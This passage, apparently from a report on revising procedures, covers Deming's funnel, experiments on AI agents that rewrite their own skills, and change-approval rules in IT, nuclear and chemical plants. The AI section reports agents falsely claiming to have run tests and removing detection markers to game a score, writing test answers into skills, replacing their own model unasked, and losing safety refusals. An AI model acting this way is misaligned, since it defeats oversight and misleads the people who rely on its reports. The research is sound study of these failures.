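NUMMI followed roughly this order, beginning as a very close copy of Takaoka and then revising its methods job by job. It deliberately made one exception early on. In Japan the team leader usually did the job analysis, but NUMMI's managers gave it to the workers, because the old plant had left the workers with so little trust in supervisors and engineers. The managers could say what was different about Fremont and why it mattered. Likewise, an agent that takes over a skill from another project should probably use it unchanged except where it can name a difference, such as another operating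 system.

### Deming's funnel: the cost of correcting every miss

An agent that tweaks its procedure after every disappointing result can make its results worse. The American statistician W. Edwards Deming used a demonstration to show why, which he described in his 1986 book *Out of the Crisis* and credited to Lloyd Nelson. Somebody drops marbles one at a time through a funnel held above a target on a table. The marbles scatter even if the funnel stays still.

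In the left-right direction, with the target at zero, marble t lands at x(t) = f(t) + e(t), where f(t) is the funnel's position and e(t) is the marble's chance scatter. The scatter averages zero, has variance σ² and doesn't depend on the other marbles. If the funnel stays over the target, f(t) is always zero and the variance of the results is σ².

Now suppose the person corrects every miss. If a marble lands two centimetres to the right of the target, the funnel moves two centimetres to the left of where it was. Its new position is

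f(t+1) = f(t) − x(t) = f(t) − [f(t) + e(t)] = −e(t),

so the next marble lands at

x(t+1) = e(t+1) − e(t).

The last miss was due to chance, so correcting for it adds an error of the same size, with the opposite sign, to the next drop. The variances of independent quantities add even when one is subtracted from the other, so the variance is now 2σ². Although each correction looked sensible, the typical miss is about 41% larger than if nobody had touched the funnel.

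Another approach is to move the funnel to wherever the last marble landed. Then x(t+1) = x(t) + e(t+1), and if the first drop starts over the target, the position after t drops is the sum of all the chance errors so far. Its variance is tσ², so after 25 drops the typical miss is five times as large as with a still funnel. Deming compared this to workers who each learn a job from the worker before. An agent that rewrites its procedure to match its last run would be doing much the same.

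Leaving the funnel alone is right only while nothing has changed. Suppose somebody bumps the table, shifting where every marble lands by a distance d to one side. With no correction, the average squared miss is σ² + d². Correcting every miss still gives 2σ² after the first correction, so even this crude method is better than leaving the funnel alone if d is larger than σ. Watching n marbles and then moving the funnel once to cancel their average miss is better still, giving σ² + σ²/n, or 1.2σ² with five marbles.

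Someone watching a marble drop through Deming's funnel sees only where it lands, but an agent often gets an error message that includes the cause. If a step fails because a folder doesn't exist, and the agent finds that somebody moved the folder yesterday, it doesn't need to wait for five failures before revising the procedure. Statisticians in Deming's tradition distinguish common causes, the many small influences that are always present, from special causes, such as a bump to the table. The warning against correcting single results applies to common causes and to cases where nobody yet knows which kind is at work.

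### Four reasons to revise a procedure

A bad result alone is therefore a poor reason to revise a procedure. The following four reasons are better because each comes with something another person can check.

| Reason | What somebody should be able to show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recurring failure | Several runs followed the procedure and failed in the same way | Reports made with the template keep leaving out refunds |
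| Repeated workaround | Several runs departed from the same step because of the same obstacle | Agents keep replacing a command that times out |
| Changed environment | A fact on which the procedure relies is no longer true | The test folder has moved |
| Lapsed reason | The purpose of the step is known and no longer applies | Receptionists print appointments although the new software doesn't crash |

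When a failure recurs, it matters whether the agent followed the procedure. If it didn't, the text may be fine and the failure lies in how the agent read or applied it. Repeated workarounds are also a sign that a procedure may need revision, one that the old car plants ignored when worker after worker did the job differently from the written method.

A change in the environment can justify revising a procedure before anything has gone wrong. NUMMI redid its job analysis when the speed of the assembly line changed. Replacing the model an agent runs on probably justifies a revision too, since people write many instructions to make up for a particular model's weaknesses.

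The need for revision is hardest to notice when the reason for a step no longer applies, because the step still works and produces no errors. NUMMI reviewed procedures only after a problem or a change of speed, so it could miss such a step for years. Takaoka's Monday review could catch it, as could a review date in the change record.

Any of these reasons is enough to examine a procedure, but the examination may not lead to a change. For example, the examiner might find that a recurring failure comes from a faulty tool, which should be repaired instead.

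One bad outcome with no known cause isn't enough reason to revise a procedure. Suppose an agent answers customers' questions well 95% of the time and fails the other 5% by chance. If it answers forty questions a day, it will fail about twice a day. If it adds a line to its instructions after each failure, it will add about 60 lines a month, none of which will address a real fault.

One success isn't enough to justify revising a procedure either. An agent that skips a step and finishes sooner may have found a better method or may have been lucky, and you can't tell which from a single run. New procedures also need more than one trial, because a competency trap can make a better method look worse the first time it is tried.

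If a team keeps editing a procedure, it will struggle to tell which edits were bad, because constant adjustment, as Levitt and March warned, leaves no version in place long enough to judge. This problem remains even though a team can restore an earlier version of a file in seconds, while a plant has to retrain people. Quick trials make sense where a program can measure the effect at once, such as whether a command runs.

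### Two borderline cases

Suppose an agent follows its written procedure for clearing old backups and deletes the only copy of a customer's records. Because the harm is severe, the team should stop using the procedure immediately. This is a countermeasure in Toyota's sense and can be lifted later. Whether to revise the text depends on what the agent did. If it followed every step, the procedure will delete another customer's records whenever the same conditions arise, so the team should correct it even after one accident. If the agent misread a date, the text may already be right, and another warning in capital letters might do little. A permission setting that prevents the agent from deleting a last copy would do more. The team should also record which accident prompted the change.

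The second case is a shortcut that has caused no trouble so far. A team's procedure requires a trial restore of the database backup before each software release. The trial takes forty minutes, and the agent that prepares releases has skipped it thirty times to meet deadlines. A repeated workaround is a reason to review the step, but the thirty smooth releases don't justify deleting it. They are almost no evidence that the backups were sound, because a bad backup causes no trouble until somebody needs it. Even if somebody had checked all thirty backups afterwards and found them sound, one backup in 200 could still be bad, since at that rate thirty in a row would be sound 86% of the time.

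The thirty departures do show that the schedule doesn't allow forty minutes just before a release. The team could run the trial overnight, or restore part of the database before each release and all of it once a week. If neither works, the step should stay in the procedure, and the schedule should leave time for it.

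## What happens when AI agents rewrite their own procedures

Many research systems now let an AI agent revise its procedures again and again, without a person judging each change. Most use some version of the same loop:

1. The agent attempts a batch of tasks with its current procedure.
2. A model, often the same one, reads the traces (records of each step the agent took) and any scores.
3. The model proposes an edit to the procedure.
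4. The system tests the edited version, usually by having the agent attempt some tasks with it.
5. The system keeps or discards the edit, and the loop starts again.

Suppose an agent that fills in spreadsheets keeps typing numbers over formulas. The model reading its traces might add the line "Check whether a cell holds a formula before writing to it". The system would keep that line if the agent then filled in more spreadsheets correctly.

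The systems differ mainly in who controls the loop and how hard it is to get an edit accepted. SkillOpt, which several 2026 studies use for comparison, runs the loop as a fixed program and allows only small patches. *Rethinking Self-Evolving Agents* (Xue and Yang, 2026) instead lets the model that writes the edits decide what to run, how much to rewrite and when to stop, an approach called Open-Ended Optimization. In *Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the method of improvement is itself a skill that the agent can improve. *FilingLoop* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) has two agents review and correct company filings and updates both agents' guidance after each batch. One of the agents in *When Self-Evolution Backfires* (Shang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) skips the test and keeps everything it writes.

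| System | What controls the loop | Test of a proposed edit | What the system keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillOpt | A fixed program | Score on a set of selection tasks | Only edits that raise the score |
| Open-Ended Optimization | The model that writes the edits | Whatever the model chooses to run | The version the model picks |
| Skill∞ | A skill that the agent can rewrite | Trial runs and an independent reviewer | A version the agent picks from those that passed review |
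| FilingLoop | A fixed program | Format, company names and copied text | Every edit that passes those checks |
| Shang and colleagues' unchecked agent | A fixed program | None | Every new skill |

Two systems from 2025 used earlier forms of the loop. The Darwin Gödel Machine, by Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues, was a coding agent that edited its own program and kept an archive of earlier versions to build on. It raised its score on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs, from 20% to 50%. Agentic Context Engineering, by Qizheng Zhang, Changran Hu and colleagues, stored lessons as separate short entries that a model could add to or correct one at a time. Some later systems, such as Hyperagents (2026), let the agent edit the method it uses to modify itself, while many others, including SkillOpt, revise skills.

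### Gains, and what they depend on

Xue and Yang compared Open-Ended Optimization with SkillOpt and with GEPA, which generates and selects variants of a text. GPT-5.5 wrote the edits for all three methods, and the researchers scored the final skills on tasks not used in the optimization loop. Open-Ended Optimization won 12 of 14 comparisons, tied one and lost one by 0.21 percentage points. Its largest lead over SkillOpt was on a mathematics benchmark, where GPT-5.5 solved 38.7% of problems with the initial skill, 50.0% after SkillOpt and 68.6% after Open-Ended Optimization.

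A weaker model, Qwen3.5-27B, did better with the fixed program. When it wrote the edits, SkillOpt led by 9.7 points on the mathematics benchmark and by 3.5 points on a search benchmark. The smaller Qwen3.5-4B could not produce a single valid action under Open-Ended Optimization.

GPT-5.5 also rewrote skills better when it could see task results. Xue and Yang had it rewrite some of the skills once without running any tasks. This raised the search benchmark score less than the full loop did, and it lowered both mathematics scores.

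Skills that agents write before attempting a task do even worse. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 87 tasks with expert-written skills. In one condition, an agent read the task and wrote a skill without solving the task, and a fresh session then had only that skill. Three combinations of agent and model scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower with these skills than with none, while the experts' skills raised their scores by 18.2 to 24.8 points. *SoK* (2026) reports that an earlier version of the benchmark found a loss of only 1.3 points, so the size of the loss is uncertain. But both versions found a loss, which is consistent with Chen's finding that skills deteriorated when models rewrote them for thirty rounds without feedback.

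Tao and colleagues ran 83 SkillsBench tasks with OpenAI's Codex CLI and one model, GPT-6 Luna. Using a single setup makes the effect of feedback easier to see.

| Skill given to the agent | Trials passed |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5% |
| Written by the agent before trying the task | 42.9% |
| Written by experts | 56.4% |
| Revised with feedback, using the original method of improvement | 55.9% |
| Revised with feedback, using a method the agent had improved | 60.7% |

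The agent's main improvement to the method was to check for progress on the problem in a new run before accepting a fix. The original method could accept a fix because the revised skill mentioned the problem.

The averages combine very different results across fields. In cybersecurity, natural science and finance, the experts' skills still scored 10 to 17 points higher than the best self-revised ones. The improved method also did worse than the original in three of the eight fields. Each skill served a single task, so these gains come from practising that task rather than from a procedure that works for many tasks.

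FilingLoop is closer to ordinary office work. Zhang and colleagues reconstructed 380 rounds of review from letters that the US Securities and Exchange Commission had sent to 96 companies. One agent looked for gaps in a filing, and another, acting for the company, corrected them. The researchers ran two versions with the same model, tools and base instructions. One updated its guidance after each batch of up to 16 tasks, and the other never did. The second version served as a control, because an agent's score could rise without any learning if later tasks happened to be easier.

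The version that learned met 27.96% of the requirements, compared with 24.28% for the fixed version, and cost 5.8% more to run. It made a harmful change to the filing in 4.5% of audited tasks, compared with 5.8% for the fixed version, a difference of about five tasks. It fully resolved only 19 of the 380 tasks, four more than the fixed version.

Zhang and colleagues ran the tasks in only one order, so the difference could be partly luck. The same model, gpt-6.1-sol, also graded the work and wrote the new guidance from the grades, so the agents may have learned partly what this grader accepts. The researchers did not measure how often human graders would agree with it.

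Gains also shrink when the tasks change. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested five methods of revising skills on trading tasks built from real and simulated market data. After five updates, they compared each agent with one that never learned, first on new tasks like the practice tasks and then on tasks with altered information or opponents.

| Method | Gain on similar tasks | Gain on altered tasks |
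|---|---|---|
| SkillBoost | 1.60 | 0.54 |
| Trace2Skill | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| SkillOpt | 0.76 | −0.27 |
| SkillGrad | 0.56 | −0.38 |
| SkillX | 0.25 | −0.09 |

The figures are in benchmark points. All five methods improved the agent's performance on similar tasks, but three worsened it on altered tasks. SkillBoost did best on both, but it comes from the same research team as the benchmark and used 3.6 times as many tokens as the agent that never learned.

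### Wrong lessons

An agent that revises its own procedures can do harm if it records wrong lessons, raises only its measured score, loses useful text, or erodes safe behaviour. A held-out test uses tasks that the agent has not learned from and that were not used to choose the edit. It guards against some of these harms much better than others.

An agent learns a wrong lesson when it writes down advice that is false, or that was true only of the case it had just seen. In one SkillsBench task, the agent had to calculate the mass of a scanned object. It had written itself a skill that said the scan was in millimetres and included a script to convert the units. In two later sessions, the agent ran the script without questioning it and did everything else correctly, but its answers were wrong by a factor of a thousand. The skill written by experts warned against this assumption. The task may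 have been ambiguous, though, because its maintainers later changed the test to also accept answers that treated the scan as being in millimetres.

A wrong lesson can also lead to more wrong lessons, because an agent reads its existing skills while writing new ones. Shang and colleagues had an agent work through 50 command-line tasks in five rounds and write new skills after each round. One version kept every skill, while the other kept a skill only if it passed several checks, including a trial on 14 separate tasks. With three basic skills written by hand and no learning, the agent solved 46% of the tasks.

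| Round | Skills kept without checks | Tasks solved | Skills kept with checks | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 48% | 5 | 52% |
| 2 | 68 | 60% | 15 | 58% |
| 3 | 105 | 62% | 25 | 62% |
| 4 | 141 | 52% | 30 | 68% |
| 5 | 179 | 50% | 37 | 72% |

The trial on separate tasks was the most useful check. Without it, the final score was 62% instead of 72%. The next most useful was a test of the skills together, in which the agent kept a new skill only if it improved the results of the whole set. Without this test, the agent kept 58 skills and solved 64% of the tasks, which suggests that some skills were harmless alone but gave conflicting advice when used together.

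These scores come from the same 50 tasks that the agent learned from, so they overstate how well it would do on new ones. The margin of error is about 15 points either way, so the fall after the third round could be partly chance. On a second benchmark of simpler tasks, the library of 179 unchecked skills still outscored the three basic skills, 65.5% to 57.5%, so even the unchecked agent had evidently learned something useful.

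Shang and colleagues also tried to repair the unchecked library. Deleting the eight skills they identified as harmful recovered only 1.7 of the 12.3 points lost since the third round. Also deleting every skill derived from those eight raised the recovery to 6.7 points. They conclude that the contamination is irreversible, but that applies only to selective deletion. A team that had saved a copy of the whole library after the third round could restore it and should get back to about 62%. The team would lose whatever the agent had learned since then, which is a reason to save copies often.

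A held-out test will catch a wrong lesson if the lesson affects enough of the tasks. Suppose an edit breaks the agent's handling of a kind of case that makes up 2% of its work. A test of 14 randomly chosen tasks will contain no such case about 75% of the time (0.98¹⁴ ≈ 0.75). A test of 100 tasks will contain none about 13% of the time.

The test also has to be up to date, because a lesson can be right when the agent learns it and become wrong later. Lin and colleagues let agents learn a pattern in the market, reversed the pattern, and then gave them two chances to learn from the new evidence. None of the methods revised the old rule reliably. An agent that kept the old rule would still have done well on a held-out test of tasks from before the reversal.

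### Gains on the measured score only

A revised procedure can raise the agent's score without improving its work. One reason is that the revision may help only on the tasks used to choose it.

Luck alone can make a revised procedure look better. Suppose an agent passes half its tasks, and a model proposes four edits to its procedure that make no difference. If the system tries each edit on a separate set of 14 tasks, the best of the four will pass about 64% on average, so a system that keeps that edit will record a gain of about 14 points even though the agent hasn't improved. This false gain grows as the model proposes more edits, unless the system also tests each edit on more tasks.

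Lin and colleagues saw something similar when they gave a system four candidate edits to choose from instead of one. The best candidate was better than before, but the system often failed to pick it, and performance on altered tasks fell by 1.46 points. Stricter rules for accepting an edit cut the rate of harmful updates from 12.4% to 6.2%, mainly because the system accepted fewer edits. It also passed over a better candidate in 16.5% of cases. Under both sets of rules, the system's own test agreed with a held-out test only about 56% of the time.

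A held-out test catches this kind of false gain as long as nobody uses it to choose among edits. If a team runs every proposal on the same hidden tasks and keeps whichever scores best, it has used those tasks for selection and needs new ones for testing.

An agent can also write the answers to a test into its own procedures. In one of the few SkillsBench tasks where a self-written skill beat the experts' skill, the agent had written its skill in the same environment where it was later graded. The skill named the faulty components of one particular web page and the labels that the tests checked for. Runs with this skill passed every time, while runs with the experts' general advice failed every time. A held-out test on a different web page would have shown that the self-written skill was useless.

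The Darwin Gödel Machine produced a false gain that would be harder to catch. Its developers noticed that the agent sometimes reported running tests it had never run. They added markers to the output of real tools so that a program could detect these false reports, then asked the system to fix the problem. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers, against its instructions. This kept the program from detecting the false reports, which had not stopped.

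New tasks would not have exposed this, because the detector would have missed it there too. The defence is to keep the scoring program where the agent cannot edit it, as Tao and colleagues do, and to have someone read the changes. Even then, an agent can learn to raise its score from a fixed grader without doing better work, as may have happened to some extent in FilingLoop. A second grader not used in the learning, or a person checking a sample of the work, would show how much of the gain is real.

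### Loss of useful text

A model that rewrites a whole document can drop useful lines. "Agentic Context Engineering" gives an example from an earlier method, in which a model rewrote all its notes at every step. By the sixtieth step the notes had grown to 18,282 tokens, and the agent got 66.7% of its tasks right. At the next step the model condensed the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, lower than the 63.7% the agent had achieved with no notes. The paper's own method stores lessons as separate entries to avoid this kind of loss.

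Any held-out test would reveal a collapse like that, but slower losses show up only if the test includes the kinds of work the agent learned earlier. Lin and colleagues tested for these losses by having agents practise one kind of trading task twice, learn from three other kinds, and then return to the first.

Four of the five skill-revision methods declined less on the first kind of task than the agent that never learned, whose results also varied from run to run. The exception, SkillOpt, declined slightly less often than that agent, but its average decline was nearly twice as large (5.6 points against 3.1). A team that counted only how often old skills got worse would have missed the larger declines. Rules about rare events are the hardest to protect by checking old skills for declines, as they are when a team compares an agent's behaviour with a baseline.

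### Safety behaviour that erodes as a side effect

An agent can become less safe while it gets better at its job, even if nobody attacks it. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), Shao, Ren and colleagues found that a coding agent refused 99.4% of harmful coding requests before it built up a memory of its past work, and 54.4% afterwards. An agent can also change much more than its memory. In September 2026, the security company Irregular reported that a coding agent had replaced its own underlying model without being asked.

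A bad request can also cause harm in later conversations. In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who asks an agent to set up a script that sends a project's private settings to an outside address, and to save this as the standard setup. Many tasks later, somebody else asks for the standard setup on a new copy of the project. The agent follows the saved skill and sends that person's settings to the same address, although the new request was harmless.

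To measure how often this happens, Mao and colleagues gave agents sequences of 18 tasks, half of them malicious, and let them update their skills after every three. They then started a new session with three harmless tasks, carrying over only the skills. They tested 21 combinations of agent and learning method, all using the same model. Every combination produced unsafe skills, and in 15 the agent did harm in the new session.

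In 12 of those 15, the agent also completed more of its harmless tasks in the new session than it did without learning, so these updates would have passed a held-out test that measured only task completion. The test also has to check for harmful actions. Somebody needs to read the skills as well, because in six combinations the agent had unsafe skills in its library but did no harm in the last three tasks.

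The researchers planted the malicious tasks, so a team with ordinary users should expect far less harm. When the researchers replaced those tasks with harmless ones, the share of new-session tasks in which the agent did harm fell from 13.1% to 1.5%.

Removing unsafe steps from a skill can also remove useful text. Mao and colleagues built a filter that checks skills when the agent writes them and again when it uses them. In tests on one agent, the filter reduced harm in a new session from 21.3% of tasks to 4.0%, but it also reduced task completion from 53.3% to 40.7%. With a second version, which tried each repaired skill on harmless tasks before accepting the repair, the agent did harm in 5.3% of tasks and completed 52.0%.

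### From benchmarks to months of real use

None of these experiments ran as long as an agent in daily use would. Lin and colleagues allowed five updates, Shang and colleagues five rounds, and Mao and colleagues six updates. FilingLoop was the longest at 380 tasks, which an agent handling forty cases a day would finish in under ten days. The length matters because the results can change direction. If Shang and colleagues had stopped after three rounds, they would have seen the unchecked agent improve in every round.

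Agents also have less feedback to learn from in real work. In the loops that produced gains, a program or model scored each attempt soon afterwards against known requirements. Tao and colleagues say their method applies only where reliable automatic scores exist. A company preparing a filing can't check it against a list of the regulator's objections, and may wait weeks to hear them. An agent that revises its procedures in the meantime is in much the same position as the agents that wrote skills without feedback.

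Finding the right skill is also harder outside a benchmark. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) reports that agents' performance on 84 SkillsBench tasks dropped substantially when they had to decide for themselves whether to load the experts' skills, and when irrelevant skills were also available. The experts' skills were available throughout. A library that grows for months will contain many more irrelevant skills. Li and colleagues also chose unusually good skills for their benchmark, with an average quality score of 10.1 out of 12, compared with 6.2 for publicly available skills.

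The benchmark gains are therefore good evidence that an agent can improve its procedures over a few dozen updates when it gets prompt and accurate feedback. They don't reliably predict whether any gain will remain after six months, or how large it will be. The harms appeared within a few updates, so a longer run gives them more chances to occur, but their rates depend heavily on what the agent encountered in each experiment.

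A team can measure the effect of revisions on its own work by using the same control as FilingLoop. The team keeps a copy of the agent with the original procedures and has it also do a random tenth of the incoming tasks, in a setting where its actions have no effect. This adds about 10% to the running cost. If the revised agent no longer does better than the copy on those tasks, the revisions have stopped helping, even if the agent's own records show steady progress.

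## Change governance: which changes organizations review beforehand, and whether review works

A team can use a control copy to see whether its revisions have helped, but only after they take effect. That is too late for some changes, because nobody can undo the harm. But reviewing every change with equal care would leave reviewers little time for the dangerous ones. Many industries therefore sort changes into classes and require prior approval for only some classes.

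### Standard, normal and emergency changes in IT

People who run large computer systems often sort changes into three classes from ITIL, a widely used set of guidance on managing IT services. A standard change is low-risk and well understood, and staff make it by following a pre-approved procedure. A normal change needs its own assessment and approval. An emergency change can't wait, for example because attackers are already using a security hole, so fewer people assess it, and they work faster.

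Suppose a bank's staff restart a payment server every month. At first they submit each restart as a normal change, with the steps, a test and a way to undo it if it fails. After several uneventful restarts, a manager approves the procedure itself, and from then on staff restart the server without asking for approval each time. If they want to add a step, they need approval again.

Many organizations send their larger normal changes, often called major changes, to a change advisory board. Its members come from several departments and meet to assess proposals. Waiting for a board gives people a reason to call a change an emergency when it isn't one. DORA, a research program at Google that surveys software teams, advises organizations to make the regular process fast and reliable enough for emergencies too.

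### Nuclear plants: when to ask the regulator first

The operator of an American nuclear plant must give the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) a safety analysis report, which describes the plant, how staff run it and why it is safe. Section 50.59 of the federal regulations (eCFR, *Changes, tests, and experiments*) sets out when the operator may depart from that description without asking the NRC first.

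The rule covers procedures as well as equipment, including the staff actions and response times assumed in the report. It applies only if a change affects a design function, how staff perform or control that function, or the analysis showing that it will work. The rule wouldn't apply to correcting a phone number in a procedure, but it probably would apply to allowing staff 15 minutes instead of 10 to close a safety valve.

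An operator must ask first if the change alters the technical specifications, which are operating limits written into the license. It must also ask if the change meets any of eight criteria, which come down to whether the change would:

- increase, more than minimally, the frequency of an accident analysed in the report or the likelihood that important safety equipment malfunctions;
- increase, more than minimally, the consequences of such an accident or malfunction;
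- make possible a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a new kind of result;
- exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material;
- depart from a method of analysis that the operator used to show the plant is safe.

None of these criteria depends on how large the change is, so changing one number in a procedure can meet one of them, while replacing a whole pump may meet none.

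An operator that makes a change without first asking the NRC must still write down why the change met none of the criteria. It keeps records of procedure changes for five years and sends the NRC a summary of all such changes at least every 24 months. If the operator misclassified a change, an inspector can find out from the written evaluation.

Under the rule, the operator compares each change with the report as it stands after earlier changes, so many minimal increases could add up, like the small edits to the file-deletion rule described earlier. The industry's guidance on the rule, NEI 96-07, which the NRC has endorsed, limits this for radiation doses. An increase counts as minimal only if it uses up no more than 10% of the gap between the current calculated dose and the regulatory limit. After *n* such changes, at least 0.9ⁿ of the original gap remains. That is about 35% after ten changes,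 and no number of them can reach the limit.

### Temporary changes, and who approves them

Nuclear plants also need a way to adjust a procedure during a shift. Suppose a procedure for testing a pump requires staff to read a particular gauge, but that gauge is out for calibration. A second gauge on the same pipe gives the same reading. Using that one changes the text of the procedure but not its intent.

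The NRC's older standard technical specifications allowed temporary changes of this kind if two members of the plant's management staff approved them, at least one of whom held a senior operator's license for that unit. The plant then had 14 days to complete its usual review. If a change altered the procedure's intent, staff had to get full approval first. Dropping the second person who confirms that a valve is shut, even for one night, would be such a change.

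Someone on shift has to judge whether the changed step keeps its original intent, and that person may want to get on with the test. The judgment requires knowing what the step is for, which often isn't written in the procedure. The later review limits the damage from a wrong judgment only if the plant can still correct the result 14 days later.

This may be why the quality rules in Appendix B to the US nuclear reactor regulations, which date from 1970, require the organizations that reviewed and approved a document to review and approve changes to it. The operator can designate another responsible organization instead. The original approvers are more likely to remember why a step is there, but they may be slow to admit that they approved a bad one, and after twenty years they may all have left.

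### Flixborough and the rules for chemical plants

In 1974, the Nypro chemical works at Flixborough in eastern England made a temporary change with almost no engineering review. The plant passed hot cyclohexane, a flammable liquid, under pressure through a row of six reactors. In March, staff found a long crack in the fifth. To keep the plant running, they removed that reactor and connected the fourth to the sixth with a temporary pipe.

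The sixth reactor stood lower than the fourth, so the pipe needed two bends. Staff fitted flexible bellows at each end and rested the pipe on scaffolding. The works engineer had left earlier that year, and the company had not replaced him. The people who planned the job drew the pipe full size in chalk on the workshop floor. Nobody calculated how the pressure would push on a bent pipe held between two bellows. Staff tested the assembly, but only below the pressure at which the safety valves would open.

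The plant restarted on 1 April and ran for two months. On 1 June the pipe gave way, and the escaping vapour exploded and killed 28 people. The official inquiry blamed the pipe, though some engineers have since argued that another failure came first.

The American standard for hazardous chemical plants came in 1992, after later disasters, but its clause on managing change covers the steps missing at Flixborough. DOE (2004), in a US Department of Energy handbook, reprints the clause. Before any change to chemicals, technology, equipment or procedures, an employer must consider:

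- the technical basis for the change;
- its effect on safety and health;
- what it alters in the operating procedures;
- how long it will last;
- who has to authorize it.

Unlike the nuclear rule, the clause doesn't send risky changes to the regulator. Each employer writes its own procedure and decides who approves.

The clause exempts a "replacement in kind", which the eCFR text of the regulation defines as one that satisfies the design specification. Swapping a worn valve for one that meets the same specification needs no review. The pipe at Flixborough wouldn't have qualified, since it replaced a reactor. In a written procedure, the nearest equivalent is correcting a path so that a step does exactly what it did before.

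This exemption requires less documentation than the nuclear rule does. OSHA (2006), the US workplace safety regulator, said in a letter of interpretation that when a manager has confirmed that a new part is a replacement in kind, the clause doesn't require the employer to keep a file proving it. This saves paperwork on harmless repairs, but if a manager wrongly treats a modification as a replacement in kind, there may be no record to check.

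A temporary change can be as dangerous as a permanent one while it is in place. *Management of change*, a state rule in the Washington Administrative Code, requires change procedures to cover temporary repairs, including those to pipes. The nuclear specifications allowed quicker approval of temporary changes only if the changes kept the procedure's intent.

### Approving a range of changes in advance

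A regulator can also approve a set of planned changes in advance. Medical software that uses AI may need frequent updates, for example when hospitals buy new scanners. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), final guidance from the US medical device regulator, explains how a manufacturer can get planned updates approved together with the product. The manufacturer submits a plan with three parts: the modifications it intends to make; the methods it will use to develop, test and introduce them; and an assessment of their impact. Once the FDA has accepted the plan, the manufacturer can make those modifications without a new submission for each.

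Suppose a company sells software that looks for lung tumours in scans. Its plan might cover retraining the software on images from new scanner models, and allow the company to release a retrained version only if it finds at least 94% of the tumours in a fixed set of test scans and raises no more false alarms than before. Using the software on children would fall outside the plan unless the plan covered them too. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the guidance also explains when a modification still requires a new submission.

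Because the test is fixed before the results are in, the company can't choose whichever measure makes a retrained version look good. The FDA also has to assess the risks of changes it hasn't seen, so the arrangement works only if the plan describes those changes narrowly, since a plan to "improve accuracy" would allow almost any change.

The NRC has proposed something similar for one of its own criteria. The proposal, which Patel (2026) reported in July in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, includes changes to section 50.59. Operators now generally need approval to adopt a new method of safety analysis unless the NRC has already approved it for that purpose. According to the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, this can discourage them from adopting more accurate computer models. Under the proposal, the NRC would approve an operator's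 program for checking its models, and the operator could then change methods within that program. The NRC rejects a single generic program because reactors and calculations vary too much, so it would have to approve a tailored process for each method.

The proposal would also let operators use risk calculations to show that an increase is minimal. They would estimate how much a change raises the frequency of reactor core damage and of large early releases of radioactive material, and they would still have to preserve safety margins and the layers of protection that back each other up. Neither proposed change was final by late October 2026, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule as the first major one completed under the same presidential order.

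In November the NRC also narrowed the role of its independent committee of safety experts. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) says the committee will focus on safety-significant issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" reactor technologies. The order behind these reforms sets tight licensing deadlines, so the reforms show what the government now wants reviewed but don't establish how much review is safe.

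### What the regimes have in common

| Regime | Can go ahead without case-by-case approval | Needs approval first | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT services | Standard changes | Normal changes; emergency changes by a faster route | A manager, colleague or board |
| US nuclear plants | Changes that meet none of the eight criteria and leave the technical specifications alone | All other changes the rule covers | The NRC |
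| US chemical plants | Replacements in kind | Other changes to the process | Whoever the employer's procedure names |
| AI medical devices | Modifications within an accepted plan | Significant modifications outside it | The FDA |

All four regimes exempt some classes of change from individual approval, and they define those classes before anyone proposes a particular change. Otherwise people in a hurry would argue each time that their change was harmless. The classes depend mainly on what a change could do and how well people understand it, rather than on how much text or equipment it alters.

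Someone close to the work usually decides which changes need prior review, because a regulator or board would have to look at every change to sort them itself. Under each regime, someone can therefore misclassify a dangerous change as harmless. The nuclear rule has the strongest protection against this, since operators must justify their classification in writing even when they don't need approval.

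The regimes also allow for urgent cases. IT has its emergency class, and a separate nuclear rule lets staff depart from a license condition in an emergency when they need to act at once to protect the public. A licensed senior operator must approve the departure beforehand, so even the fastest route requires approval, though it may come from one person in the control room.

### DORA's survey on outside approval

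These regimes assume that review catches bad changes. The best-known evidence against this comes from DORA's yearly survey of people who build and run software. DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* (2019) drew on almost 1,000 respondents. Those whose organizations required a board or a senior manager outside the team to approve significant changes were 2.6 times more likely to be in the group with the worst delivery performance. DORA found no link between formal approval and a lower rate of failed changes.

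DORA attributes this to the size of releases. When approval is slow, teams save up changes and release them together, and a large release is more likely to fail and harder to repair. The survey data also fit this explanation.

The figure of 2.6 is weaker evidence against boards than it seems, because some of the link between boards and poor performance follows from how DORA measures performance. DORA ranks teams by how often they release software, how long a change takes to reach users, how many changes fail and how quickly the team restores service. Waiting for a board adds to the time a finished change takes to reach users, which was typically between one and six months for teams in the lowest group.

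Outside review might reduce failures even though the survey found no link between them, because a survey taken at one time can't show what caused what. Suppose changes to risky systems would fail 20% of the time without outside review, and a board cuts this to 10%. Changes to simpler systems fail 10% of the time without a board. A survey would find the same failure rate in both groups, although the boards had halved failures in the risky systems. Failures could also lead to review. DORA observes that organizations often respond to failed releases by adding approvals, which would make boards more common where failures were already frequent.

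DORA recruited respondents through its own and its sponsors' contacts and asked them to pass the survey on, so the sample leans towards people who already know the methods DORA recommends. Its measure also counts failures without weighting them by severity, so a review board that let through fifty small faults but stopped one that would have lost customers' money would look useless.

*Accelerate*, a 2018 book by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, reported a similar result earlier. It found that outside approval slowed delivery and "had no correlation with change fail rate" (quoted in Johnston, 2021, *What the FCA found when analyzing 1 million production changes*). This finding comes from the same line of surveys, so it has many of the same weaknesses. Together, the surveys give good reason to doubt that outside boards make ordinary software releases much safer, but they are not enough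 to support the book's stronger claim that such approval is worse than none.

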